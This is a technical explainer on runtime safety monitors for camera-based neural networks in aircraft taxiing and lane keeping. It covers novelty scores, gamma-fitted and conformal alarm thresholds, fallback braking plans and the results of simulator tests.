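The scores that were excellent at detecting the pavilion were poor at detecting ordinary mistakes, and the score that was best at detecting ordinary mistakes was nearly useless on the pavilion. This split didn't appear on German speed limit signs, where Pohland and Tomlin got 0.94 and 0.97 on the same two tests. These networks are classifiers. A regression network for taxiing has no class probability, so it can't use the score in the last row. But for taxiing too, a score can have a high AUROC on novel scenes and still be near chance on the network's everyday errors.

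The runway crossing is the obvious test case for taxiing, as TaxiNet still handled it badly after retraining on images of it. A score based only on distance from the training set probably wouldn't rise there, because the set now includes those images. Dropout variance may do better, since the high-priority example that Byun and colleagues show is an image taken near an intersection, with no visible centerline.

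## Setting the alarm threshold

Even a score that ranks frames well needs a threshold for raising the alarm. The threshold can be set using normal images, which are plentiful, to give a predictable false alarm rate, or using recorded faults, which are scarce, to bound the miss rate.

### Fitting a distribution to normal scores

SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor for lane keeping, takes its threshold from normal driving alone. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe the procedure:

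1. Drive in normal conditions and compute the reconstruction error of every frame.
2. Fit a *gamma distribution* to these errors.
3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate ε.
4. Set the threshold at θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F is the fitted cumulative distribution. A normal frame exceeds this level with probability ε.

The gamma distribution covers only positive numbers and has a long right tail. Its density is

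f(e) = β^α e^(α−1) exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

where α sets the shape, β is the rate, and the mean is α/β. It suits reconstruction errors because the mean of many squared pixel errors follows it approximately, if each pixel error is roughly normal with its own variance. The fit uses maximum likelihood, which picks the α and β that make the observed errors most probable.

For a variational autoencoder and the DAVE-2 driving images, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392. That is a mean error of 0.038 with a standard deviation of 0.010, and it implies these thresholds:

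| Accepted false alarm rate ε | Threshold θ |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.076 |

(The paper calls β a rate but prints the estimation formula for its inverse, the scale. Anyone reimplementing the method should check which of the two their software returns.)

A designer could set the threshold by counting instead of fitting a curve, as Richter and Roy did when they flagged any image with a larger error than 99% of the training images. The curve helps when ε has to be very small. Suppose an aircraft taxis for 20 minutes at one image per second, and the designer accepts a 1% chance of a false stop over the whole trip. If the 1,200 images are treated as independent, ε would have to be about 0.000008. Counting would need well over 100,000 normal images to find the threshold for that rate. The gamma curve gives a threshold immediately, but that threshold depends on the shape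 of the curve's tail, where there are hardly any recorded images.

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues checked the false alarm rate on three steering networks in the Udacity simulator. These are the results for the variational autoencoder:

| Target ε | Normal conditions | With darkness, rain, snow or fog added |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The measured false-alarm rate is close to the target at 5% and below it at 1%. The comparison is only approximate, because the measured rates are shares of 30-frame windows, about three seconds each, while ε applies to single frames. In the right-hand column, an alarm is false if no crash or road departure followed it. The rate there is two to five times the target because the procedure controls false alarms only on images like those used for the fit.

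The procedure does not control the miss rate, because its calculation uses no faulty frames. With the same 5% target, the variational autoencoder missed 23% of the windows that led to a crash or road departure, and a convolutional autoencoder missed 96%. The convolutional autoencoder did better on normal driving, with a false alarm rate of 2.2%.

A more recent version of the idea limits false alarms per run instead of per frame, which is closer to what an operator cares about. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), on monitors for robot control models, uses only successful runs and divides them into two groups. The first group gives the average score at each time step, and the second sets how far above that average the threshold is. The share of new successful runs that raise any alarm then stays below a chosen limit, if those runs resemble the calibration runs. The method does not limit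 how many failures the monitor misses.

### Calibrating on recorded faults

To bound the miss rate, a designer needs runs in which the network failed. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, showed that a few dozen can be enough. *Conformal prediction* is a family of statistical methods that rank a new case among recorded ones and don't assume any particular distribution. Their algorithm covers a single decision. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, by Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, adapts it to a vehicle that checks its score at every time step:

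1. Record a set of runs, saving the score, the network's estimate and the true position and heading at each step.
2. In each run, find the first step at which the perception error exceeds the tolerance, which is 1.3 m or 7 degrees in their taxiing test. Keep the score from that step and ignore the rest of the run.
3. Drop the runs without a fault. The n scores that remain are the *fault scores*.
4. For a new image with score a, compute q = (number of fault scores above a + 1) / (n + 1).
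5. Raise the alarm if q ≤ 1 − δ, where δ is a risk level that the designer chooses.

The rule raises an alarm unless the new score is unusually low for a fault. (If the new score equals some of the fault scores, the algorithm breaks the tie at random, which hardly matters for a continuous score.)

Suppose the designer has 49 recorded faults and wants to miss at most 10% of new ones. The guarantee below bounds the miss rate by δ + 1/(n + 1). With n = 49, the second term is 0.02, so δ has to be 0.08. The alarm then sounds when q ≤ 0.92, meaning that at most 45 of the 49 fault scores are above the new score. In other words, it sounds when the new score is at or above the fourth-lowest fault score.

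If a new fault comes from the same conditions as the other 49, its score is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the fault only if its score is among the lowest four, which has a probability of 4/50, or 8%.

This is below the 10% the designer asked for because the term 1/(n + 1) allows for rounding that wasn't needed here. Setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest score would give exactly 5/50, with fewer false alarms. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses a rounding rule that would also set the threshold there.

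### Why only the first fault counts

The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 50 scores is equally likely. Neighbouring frames from one run aren't exchangeable, because their scores are nearly the same. Using one score from each independently recorded run avoids the problem, however strongly the frames within a run depend on one another.

Keeping only the first fault does not reduce safety, because the monitor must raise an alarm by then and the vehicle never returns to the network after switching to the fallback. The monitor also tests every earlier frame. An early alarm can only reduce the number of misses, but it may be false, and the guarantee does not limit false alarms.

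*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) also keeps one score per run, but takes it from the frame that is hardest to detect. For a novelty monitor, that would be the faulty frame with the lowest score. A threshold set this way would catch every faulty frame in most runs, which is more than a one-way fallback needs, and it would cause more false stops because it is lower.

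### The bound and the number of faults

The full guarantee is

P(miss) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

where TV measures how far operating conditions differ from those of the recorded runs. If they are the same, TV is zero.

The second term sets a minimum number of recorded faults. With five, by the ranking argument, a new fault has a 1/6 chance, or 17%, of scoring below all of them. Even the lowest of the five scores is therefore too high a threshold to guarantee a miss rate of 10%, so the monitor has to sound the alarm on every image to meet that target. In general, δ is what remains of the target after subtracting 1/(n + 1), and it has to be positive, so n must exceed 1/target − 1. That means at least 10 faults for a target of 10%, 100 for 1% and 1,000 for 0.1%.

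Randomising the alarm helps only a little. Luo and colleagues prove that, with n faults, any rule based on the order of the scores has a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1) × target. With five faults and a 10% target, the rate is at least 40%. They suggest having about 1.5 times the minimum number of faults, or about 30 for a target of 5%.

Ordinary statistical testing needs many more faults. Luo and colleagues use a standard inequality for comparison, and it requires about 150 recorded faults to show with 95% confidence that a fixed threshold misses at most 10% of faults, even if the threshold catches all of them.

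The conformal method needs fewer recorded faults because its guarantee is weaker. Its 8% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 49 faults that the designer might have recorded. A particular set may contain unusually high scores and so give a threshold that is too high. If the threshold is the fourth-lowest of 49 scores, the monitor's true miss rate has about a 26% chance of exceeding 10%. Feldman and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they averaged over ten calibration sets of 50 simulated faults each. Their own monitor stayed within the bound, but one of the alternative scores slightly exceeded it, which they attribute to having only ten sets.

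The 8% miss rate is also an average over kinds of fault. If 80% of the faults happen in rain and 20% at a runway crossing, a monitor that misses 2.5% of the rain faults and 30% of the crossing faults misses 8% overall. A separate threshold for the crossing would fix this, but it would need its own set of crossing faults and a way to tell, without the camera network, that the aircraft has reached the crossing.

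Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to one driver, who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, but more to a company with a large fleet. If snow at one airport causes the monitor to miss a danger on one aircraft, the same may well happen on every aircraft taxiing there that morning.

### A useless score still meets the bound

The bound on the miss rate holds however well or poorly the score predicts error. Luo and colleagues showed this with a robot that picks up objects. Their score was a network's predicted probability that a grasp would succeed. With δ at 0.05, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successes. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the false alarm rate rose to 90–95%.

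The same would happen on a runway if the score were random. About 92% of all images would score above a threshold set at the fourth-lowest of 49 fault scores. The monitor would catch 92% of the faults, but it would also stop the aircraft almost at once when nothing was wrong.

Designers should therefore judge a score by its false alarms, because calibration can give even a poor score a low miss rate. They can check for false alarms before deployment by applying the threshold to fault-free runs and counting how many it would stop. If it would stop too many, the calibration set may contain too few faults, since a small n forces the threshold down. If adding faults doesn't help, the scores of faulty and fault-free frames overlap, and only a better score will reduce the false alarms.

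The calibration also works on scores that don't measure novelty. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) applies it to a classifier trained to recognise TaxiNet's failures.

### What breaks the guarantee

The TV term is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Here it compares the distribution of the position, estimate and score at the first fault in the recorded runs with their distribution in operation.

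Suppose the designer recorded faults in rain and darkness, and the aircraft moves to an airport where 30% of the faults come from snow. If the snow faults look nothing like the recorded ones, TV is 0.3 and the bound rises from 10% to 40%. In the worst case, the monitor misses every snow fault. The designer can't calculate TV from the recorded runs alone, so can't tell from them when the bound has stopped being useful.

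Three changes are likely to raise TV:

- New weather produces faults with scores that the recorded runs don't contain.
- A new runway has different markings and surroundings, which can change both the errors and the scores.
- A changed controller takes the aircraft to different positions, so the first fault happens in front of a different view. Chakraborty and Bansal found TaxiNet's estimates especially poor near the runway's edge, so a controller that lets the aircraft wander would produce different faults from one that holds it close to the centerline.

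Retraining the network or the autoencoder has a similar effect, because the old fault scores then come from a system that no longer exists.

The algorithm uses only the faulty runs, so a change in how often faults occur does no harm, and a designer can record in bad weather to collect faults faster. But the mix of faults, including the share from each kind of weather, has to match the mix in operation.

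Sinha and colleagues treat the term as zero if two conditions hold. The mix of environments must be the same in the recorded runs as in operation. The recorded runs must also use the controller that will later operate, with a supervisor that has access to the true position and stops the aircraft at the first fault. In operation, the monitor replaces the supervisor. In their taxiing simulation, the measured miss rate stayed within the bound at every δ they tried.

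Counting misses in service needs care because a good monitor stops the aircraft before many faults can happen. For example, if early alarms prevent 90 of 100 faults and the monitor misses eight of the other ten, it has missed 8% of the faults that would have occurred without it but 80% of those that did occur. The promised 10% miss rate is a share of all the faults that would have occurred without the monitor.

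### Smoothing over frames

SelfOracle compares the mean of the last k reconstruction errors with the threshold to keep a single odd frame from raising the alarm. This delays the alarm when conditions change, because the mean still includes errors from normal frames.

Suppose the error jumps from its normal average m₀ to a new level m₁ and stays there. After j novel frames, the mean of the last k is

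m₀ + (j/k)(m₁ − m₀)

so the alarm sounds when j reaches k(θ − m₀)/(m₁ − m₀), rounded up. The table uses SelfOracle's fitted values, m₀ = 0.038 and θ = 0.065, and an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. The distances run from the first novel frame to the alarm.

| New error level | Frames averaged | Alarm on novel frame | Distance at 10 images/s | Distance at 1 image/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1 | 1 | 0 m | 0 m |
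| 0.100 | 5 | 3 | 1 m | 10 m |
| 0.100 | 10 | 5 | 2 m | 20 m |
| 0.075 | 5 | 4 | 1.5 m | 15 m |
| 0.075 | 10 | 8 | 3.5 m | 35 m |

At ten images per second the delay is tolerable. At one image per second, a ten-frame average can let the aircraft travel 35 m on bad estimates. If it points 7 degrees away from the centerline during those seven seconds, it drifts about 4.3 m sideways. (As printed, SelfOracle's formula averages the k frames before the current one, which would add another frame to each delay.)

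Averaging also narrows the spread of normal scores, so the threshold can be lower. If frames were independent, the 1% threshold for a ten-frame mean would be about 0.046 instead of 0.065, and an error level of 0.075 would trigger the alarm on the third novel frame instead of the eighth. Consecutive camera frames are similar, so the threshold can't drop as far, and the designer has to refit the distribution to the smoothed scores to set it. SelfOracle's fit used unsmoothed errors, which may partly explain why its false alarm rate was 0.2% when the target was 1%.

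With conformal calibration, the smoothing has to be applied before the fault scores are collected. The bound then holds despite the delay from smoothing, but the delay causes false alarms. If the reconstruction error jumps from 0.038 to 0.100 at the first fault, a ten-frame mean is only 0.044 at that step, which is within the ordinary range of smoothed normal scores. A threshold low enough to catch such faults will also stop many normal runs. Smoothing works better when conditions worsen gradually, so the score has time to rise before the error leaves the tolerance.

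A designer can also calibrate the threshold for an early warning. Feldman and colleagues built a monitor that tells a test pilot when to abandon a manoeuvre. They take each fault score from 0.25 seconds before the simulated aircraft exceeds its safety limit, so a later alarm counts as a miss. On a taxiing aircraft, taking the score from one second before the first fault would give 5 m of extra room. This would work only for faults that build up gradually, because the image and its score are still normal one second before a sudden fault.

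## Testing the monitor in closed loop: aircraft taxiing

A closed-loop test covers the whole sequence from the change in the image to the point where the aircraft stops. A threshold that catches 90% of recorded faults can still let the aircraft leave the runway, because the aircraft has to stop after the alarm and may already be pointing at the edge. The two main tests on taxiing networks used the novelty score for opposite purposes. In the Collins Aerospace demonstration of 2020, it helped to decide when a slowed or stopped aircraft could return to normal taxiing, while in the Stanford experiment of 2023, it decided when to stop.

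### Stopping on position instead of novelty

Collins Aerospace based its demonstration on ASTM F3269-17, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions", meaning functions that engineers cannot fully verify. In the demonstration, the complex function was the taxiing network. Under the standard, the complex function does the normal work while a monitor checks for unsafe behaviour, and a switch hands control to a safer alternative when the monitor detects any. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the alternative, but not the complex function. One aim of the standard is to let a manufacturer change the complex function later without recertifying the whole vehicle.

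Collins's goals were to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and to avoid stopping it there unnecessarily. Four monitors ran alongside the network.

| Monitor | What it computes | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | cross-track error, by adding up the GPS velocity signal over time | by preference |
| Computer vision | cross-track error, by finding the painted line with edge and pattern detection | when GPS is missing or less accurate than the vision estimate |
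| Inertial | cross-track error, from measured accelerations | when neither of the other two is available |
| Network confidence | whether the camera image is representative of the training data | when deciding whether to resume after an intervention |

The first three estimate the aircraft's position without the network. Two of them drift because they add up small errors along with the real motion. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s becomes a position error of 3 m after a minute, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² becomes one of 4.5 m after 30 seconds. The computer vision estimate resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available from the other two.

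A selector picks the position monitor with the highest confidence. A *contingency manager* then uses braking profiles and a runway database to predict where the aircraft would stop, and commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Collins generated both programs from formal specifications, with a proof that the programs meet their specifications.

SLOW is meant to prevent needless stops. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop from 5 m/s but only about 3 m from 2.5 m/s. If it points 10 degrees away from the centerline, it moves 2.2 m sideways while stopping from the higher speed and 0.5 m from the lower. The slower aircraft can therefore keep moving for longer before it has to stop, which gives the network's estimate time to improve and the monitors' uncertainty time to shrink.

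The SLOW and HALT commands depend on the predicted cross-track error, and none of the four monitors, as Collins describes them, checks the network's two outputs directly. A perception error therefore has no effect on the commands until it starts to move the aircraft. This avoids alarms for errors that the controller would have handled, but the system can react only after the aircraft has begun to go off course, so it needs room to the side.

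To create faults, Collins deliberately trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and then taxied at 16:00. Another learned only from afternoon images and taxied at 12:00. Videos show the morning-only network first without the monitors and then with them, when they intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins gives no number of runs, miss rate or false alarm rate. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), a conference paper on the demonstration, claims only that it "shows how several advanced technologies could be used to ensure safe operation".

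Position estimates triggered the stops in this demonstration, so it is not evidence that a novelty score would have caught the fault. Training a network on one half of the day and testing it on the other would be a natural test of such a score. The demonstration does show that monitoring position is a practical alternative for any aircraft with a usable GPS signal. The position monitors only need to be accurate enough to tell whether the aircraft is about to leave the runway, not accurate enough to steer by.

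### The detector that watched the camera images

Two monitors in the table use the camera, but only the confidence monitor compares the image with the training data. Collins does not specify that monitor's method, but it was probably the variational autoencoder that Byun and Rayadurgam describe in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020). They worked at the University of Minnesota, a partner in the Collins project, and integrated their monitor into a prototype taxiing system.

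The score uses only the code z, which has κ numbers:

conf(z) = ( ∏ᵢ exp(−zᵢ²/2) )^(1/κ)

This is the same as exp(−m/2), where m is the average of the squared code numbers. Higher values mean less novelty, and the maximum is 1. If the squares average 1, as expected for random draws from the standard normal distribution, the confidence is 0.61. With eight code numbers, changing one from 1 to 4 lowers the confidence to 0.24. With 100 code numbers, the same change lowers it only to 0.56, so a single unusual feature can go unnoticed in a large code.

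An image whose code numbers are all zero gets a confidence of 1, higher than that of a typical training image. An autoencoder might produce such a code for a blank or washed-out frame. The divergence score has a similar weakness. In the Collins design, high confidence lets the aircraft resume, so a failed camera could return control to the network. The position monitors would still be running, though, and could slow or halt the aircraft again.

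Byun and Rayadurgam report that the monitor ran in real time with moderate computing overhead and could flag unusual images. Their examples show normal conditions, the end of the runway, skid marks and the runway's edge. The confidence roughly followed how common each kind of scene was in the training data.

That is the right behaviour for a novelty score, but the examples differ in how much they affect the network's estimates. Low confidence would be a useful warning near the edge, where Chakraborty and Bansal found TaxiNet's estimates badly wrong. It might not be useful on skid marks, since the tire mark that Fremont and colleagues painted on their simulated runway hardly affected TaxiNet. The two groups tested different copies of the network, so the comparison is only suggestive. Byun and Rayadurgam publish no miss or false alarm rates and say that the monitor still needs ways to assess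 its confidence measure.

When the score is used to permit recovery, a familiar image wrongly rated as novel makes the aircraft wait longer than necessary. If a strange image is wrongly rated as familiar, the network gets control back too early, but the position monitors can still catch any resulting deviation. The monitor in the Stanford experiment had the harder job of triggering the stop itself, without that backup.

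### Keeping a stopping plan ready

In the X-Plane 11 experiment in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, the only reliable measurement after a camera fault is the aircraft's speed, which comes from wheel encoders. Speed alone is not enough to determine the aircraft's position on the runway, so the fallback must be safe when the position is unknown. The researchers chose braking to a stop. A stopped aircraft stays in place, so the remaining requirement is that it stops within 6 m of the centerline.

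The controller secures this by *model predictive control* (MPC), which repeatedly solves a planning problem over the next few seconds and carries out only the first command. Once a second it computes two plans:

1. a normal plan, which follows the centerline at about 5 m/s;
2. a stopping plan, which uses only the speed measurement and brings the aircraft to rest on the runway.

Both plans must begin with the same command, so once the controller carries it out, the aircraft is one step into a valid stopping plan. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the aircraft continues with that plan. Otherwise, the controller makes two new plans.

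The stopping plan has to work for every position and heading that the tolerance allows, up to 1.3 m and 7 degrees away from the estimate. Suppose that the aircraft seems to point straight along the runway and brakes evenly over the 5-second planning horizon. It rolls 12.5 m, and a hidden heading error of 7 degrees takes it 1.5 m sideways. Subtracting that and the 1.3 m from the 6 m limit leaves 3.2 m, so the controller would have to keep the estimated position within 3.2 m of the line. (This assumes that the aircraft doesn't steer while it brakes. The actual plans can include steering.)

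Sinha and colleagues show why a landing plan has to exist before the alarm. They simulated a drone that had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe, such as a busy road. When the controller looked for a landing plan only after its vision had failed, the drone came down in the unsafe strip. When the controller always kept a landing plan, the drone slowed down before the strip and crossed only when it had a safe place to land on the other side.

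The proof requires the stopping plan to work for every disturbance within known limits. For nonlinear motion like an aircraft's, the paper suggests approximating this by checking a random sample of disturbances. The aircraft also brakes if the planner finds no plan that meets all the constraints.

### The X-Plane tests

The researchers trained the perception network on 40,000 labelled images from clear mornings. It is a plain network with four layers of 256 units. Its input is a greyscale image of 256 × 128 pixels, compared with 8 × 16 for the earlier Stanford network. More complex networks did little better on the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder trained on the same images, with three layers of 128 units and a code of 64 numbers. Its reconstruction error is the novelty score.

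Every run began in clear weather with good visibility. Two thirds of the runs stayed clear. In the other third, the researchers picked one of seven changes at random:

- night-time darkness
- motion blur
- random pixel noise
- rain
- rain with motion blur
- snow on the tarmac
- falling snow with snow on the tarmac

They also drew a severity from 1 (a slight difference) to 5 (an almost completely blocked view). The change began between 13 and 19 seconds into the run and took 5 seconds to reach full severity, in which time an aircraft at 5 m/s travels 25 m. The aircraft left the runway in all 20 of the paper's example runs with rain and no monitor.

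The researchers first recorded 100 runs to calibrate the alarm threshold with the conformal method, then tested the monitor on 900 new runs with the same mix of conditions. They report four results.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Miss rate | within the promised bound at every setting |
| False alarm rate | near zero for bounds on the miss rate down to 5% |
| Runway departures, with the bound at 10% | none observed |
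| Stopped runs that would otherwise have failed, with the bound at 10% | over 80% |

A false alarm here is a stop in a run where the perception error never exceeded the tolerance. The last row is based instead on whether the aircraft would have left the runway if the simulation had continued without the fallback. Almost none of the stops were false alarms, but close to a fifth may have been unnecessary because the aircraft would have stayed on the runway. In those runs the estimate was probably outside its tolerance, but the error would not have taken the aircraft more than 6 m from the line. The paper lists these stops as a limitation and suggests tuning monitors to react only to errors that lead to failures.

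The absence of departures is a strong result, because without the monitor the aircraft would have left the runway in most of the runs that were stopped. About 300 of the 900 test runs should have included one of the seven changes. Zero departures in 300 such runs would put the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, for the same mix of changes. The paper pools the seven types, and each had only about 43 test runs. Zero departures in 43 runs would still be compatible with a rate of up to 7%.

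### How much the score had to do

The threshold rested on little data. About 33 of the 100 calibration runs should have included a change, and some mild changes may never have produced a fault. With 20 to 39 recorded faults and a 5% bound, the conformal rule puts the threshold at the lowest fault score. A near-zero false alarm rate at that threshold means that almost every fault-free run stayed below the scores of all recorded faults.

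This clean separation is expected given how the runs were built. The image changes from clear to degraded within seconds, and the reconstruction error and the perception error rise together. Any score that reliably distinguishes a clear morning from bad weather would do well. The test doesn't show whether the monitor's score is higher for a 5 m error than for a 2 m error.

The runs with mild changes are the most informative, because a slight change can raise the score without making the estimates bad. But the pooled false alarm rate could hide frequent false alarms in these runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of the 300 changed runs stayed within the tolerance and the monitor needlessly stopped 20 of them. If it stopped none of the 600 clear runs, the pooled rate would be 20 false alarms in 640 fault-free runs, or 3%, even though the monitor needlessly stopped the aircraft in half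 of the mild-weather runs. A separate false alarm rate for runs with slight changes would show whether this happens.

Most night scenes probably scored higher than clear mornings, even though darkness might in principle lower a reconstruction error. Night was one of the seven changes, and if it caused about a seventh of the faults, the monitor could have missed at most about a third of the night faults while keeping the total miss rate at 5%. The night results don't cover a dead camera, because X-Plane's night runway isn't a blank frame.

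Three other features of the test would be hard to reproduce in service. First, the calibration runs came from the same mix of weather as the test runs, which makes the shift term in the bound zero. The 900 runs do not cover an airport with fog or an unfamiliar runway surface. Second, none of the seven changes reproduces the failures Fremont and colleagues found on bright days, when the aircraft's shadow or a runway crossing caused TaxiNet to make errors. Third, the calibration runs needed the aircraft's true position at every step. A simulator supplies this, but a real aircraft would need another accurate positioning system during calibration.

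The Stanford aircraft also cannot return to normal operation after a stop, so it stays on the runway until someone moves it. Letting it resume when the score falls would weaken the guarantee, because the 10% bound covers only the first fault of a run. If the aircraft resumed and met a second, independent fault, and each fault had a 10% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one would be 19%. Collins could permit recovery because its position monitors kept checking the aircraft after the network resumed control.

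### Slow changes over many runs

Conditions can also drift so slowly that no single run looks unusual, as when a camera mount loosens, a lens gets dirty, or the evenings get darker. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built a detector for such gradual drift and tested it on a camera-based taxiing system in X-Plane 11. The detector treats each taxi run, rather than each frame, as one observation.

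The method uses a small neural network, the *recency classifier*, which receives one new run and one old run in random order and guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, the two runs are interchangeable and the guess is right half the time, however good the classifier is. Repeated correct guesses are therefore evidence of a change. After each guess, the method adds the new run to the training data and trains the classifier a little more, so it can learn to recognise changes it had never seen before.

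The detector sums up the guesses in a martingale. After n guesses, of which S were right,

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

A correct guess multiplies M by about 1.46, and a wrong one by about 0.54. If there is no change, these balance, so the expected value of M stays at 1. By Doob's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches a level C is then at most 1/C. With C = 100, the chance of a false alert is at most 1% over the entire sequence of runs.

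The formula also shows how long an alert takes. The table gives the typical number of runs for classifiers of different accuracy.

| Share of guesses that are right | Runs before M reaches 100 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13 |
| 90% | about 17 |
| 75% | about 36 |
| 60% | usually never |

At 60%, the wrong guesses cancel more than the right ones add. (Luo and colleagues use a constant of 1 in the exponent. With 0.4 instead, a classifier that is right 60% of the time would reach 100 after about 230 runs, but an accurate one would take longer than it does now.)

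In their experiments, Luo and colleagues detected gradually worsening conditions up to 11 times as fast as a baseline from earlier work. Whenever there was a shift, the alert came before a failure. They also tested the method in hardware, on a free-floating robot of the kind used to develop spacecraft navigation. These results cover a limited set of shifts, and the mathematical guarantee applies only to false alerts, not to how soon the method detects a real change.

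Luo and colleagues say the method is not meant to trigger a fallback during a run. It needs at least 13 runs to raise an alert, so it could not stop an aircraft that has just driven into rain. A fleet gathers runs faster, so the detector suits an operator with many aircraft and slowly changing conditions. An alert would prompt engineers to recalibrate the alarm threshold or retrain the network. It also addresses the weakest term in the conformal bound by warning the operator that conditions have shifted and the old calibration may no longer hold.

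The detector does not measure perception error either. The classifier may succeed because of a newly painted building beside the runway that TaxiNet ignores. Luo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the system's performance may look normal until it suddenly collapses. The drawback is that investigations will occasionally find nothing wrong.

### Rules about behaviour over time

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022), by NASA and Boeing researchers, describes a monitor that does not score the image. It combines two tools on a centerline-tracking network with wing cameras, again in X-Plane. During development, SYSAI builds a statistical model of when the system stays safe. R2U2 runs on board and checks rules about the system's signals one or ten times a second.

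SYSAI treats the network, the controller and the simulator as one black box. It runs a simulation, fits a statistical model to the outcome, and chooses the starting conditions that would make the next run most informative. It concentrates on the boundary between safe and unsafe runs, so it runs few simulations whose result is already obvious.

In the example, the researchers varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and recorded whether the cross-track error stayed below a limit. Almost no runs stayed below 30 feet (9 m), and about half stayed below 40 feet (12 m). Runs that started left of the centerline did much better than those that started right of it. The researchers suggest examining the training data, the camera placement or the controller. These results reflect the starting conditions more than the network's ordinary performance, but an engineer could use a map of them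 to decide which limits R2U2 should enforce.

R2U2's rules use *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how signals change over time. The simplest rules apply at every instant, such as a check that the network's estimate of cross-track error stays below 30 m. Other rules allow short lapses, which the controller can correct, and raise an alarm only for lasting ones. One such rule should raise an alarm when a heading error above 10 degrees lasts more than about 10 seconds. At 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off the line moves 8.7 m sideways in that time, more than the 6 m limit of the Stanford test. A designer would have to shorten this time limit for a narrow runway or a faster aircraft.

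(As printed, the rule requires the heading error to stay above 10 degrees until it falls to 8 or less. An error of 9 degrees satisfies neither condition, so the rule would raise an alarm at once. Anyone reimplementing it should write that an error above 10 degrees must be followed by one of 8 or less within 9 seconds.)

When a rule fails, a switch replaces the network's output with that of a fallback component. He and colleagues suggest that the fallback either estimate the aircraft's position from its speed and direction (dead reckoning) or stop the aircraft and call a remote operator. Dead reckoning could keep the aircraft moving through a brief fault, until the drift in its position estimate becomes too large.

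Rules on the network's outputs can miss failures. Boeing's TaxiNet could never break the 30 m rule because its outputs are normalised. A network that kept reporting a small, steady position error while the aircraft drifted would satisfy every rule about large or persistent errors. R2U2 can also use other signals, such as redundant sensors or a confidence value for the network's output, and a novelty score could be one of them. The rules, rather than a moving average, would then determine how long a high score must last before the system acts.

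The case study also includes dirt or an insect partially blocking the camera lens. This is useful for comparison with an autoencoder, whose mean squared error changes little for small objects. A spot on the lens also stays in place from frame to frame, unlike a passing shadow, so rules about duration could help distinguish the two. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* extends the approach to give designers feedback and links it to the assurance objectives of EASA, the European aviation safety regulator.

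### Trials outside the simulator

There is little evidence from real aircraft. For taxiing, the evidence is DARPA's exercise with a disturbed camera feed, for which DARPA published no counts. Collins has since extended its run-time assurance work to flight. Cofer's later talk, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, reports a flight demonstration in which monitors guarded a neural network that avoids collisions with other aircraft. The demonstration supports the general architecture, but a collision-avoidance network does not estimate the aircraft's position from a runway image, so the flight provides little evidence about novelty scores for taxiing.

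*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a landing system in which a network locates features in the image and outputs an uncertainty for each one. The system computes the aircraft's position and orientation from these features, then checks the features against each other with a version of *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM). A GPS receiver uses RAIM to check whether its satellite signals agree when it has more of them than it needs. Similarly, a feature in the wrong place should disagree with the others.

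TaxiNet outputs only a position and a heading, so there is nothing to cross-check. To allow a check, a taxiing network would have to locate several points along the centerline and the runway edges, and a geometric calculation would turn them into the two estimates. The check would measure how inconsistent the points are, in metres or pixels, rather than how novel the image is, so a wet runway with clearly visible markings need not raise an alarm. It would still miss an error that moved all the points together, which could happen if the network followed the wrong painted line at a runway crossing.

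## Testing the monitor in closed loop: lane keeping

The Stanford aircraft braked when its monitor raised an alarm, but in most lane-keeping tests the alarm does not affect the car. The steering network drives a simulated car until the car crashes or leaves the road, and researchers then run the monitor on the recorded images to check whether it would have raised an alarm in time.

Running the monitor offline on a recording gives the same first alarm as a live drive, provided the monitor can keep up with the camera, because the monitor has no influence on the car before that alarm. After the alarm, a live car would slow down or stop, and its images would no longer match the recording. Offline tests therefore can't show whether the fallback would have prevented the crash. They may also count later alarms and crashes that wouldn't have happened with a working fallback.

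### SelfOracle's drives

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor with the gamma-fitted threshold, on three networks that output a steering angle. DAVE-2 and Epoch are convolutional networks that steer from single images. Chauffeur uses convolutional layers to extract features from each image and passes the features from the last 100 images to a recurrent network. The training images came from people driving ten laps of each of three Udacity tracks (lake, jungle and mountain) at up to 30 mph. All three networks could drive several laps in normal conditions without crashing.

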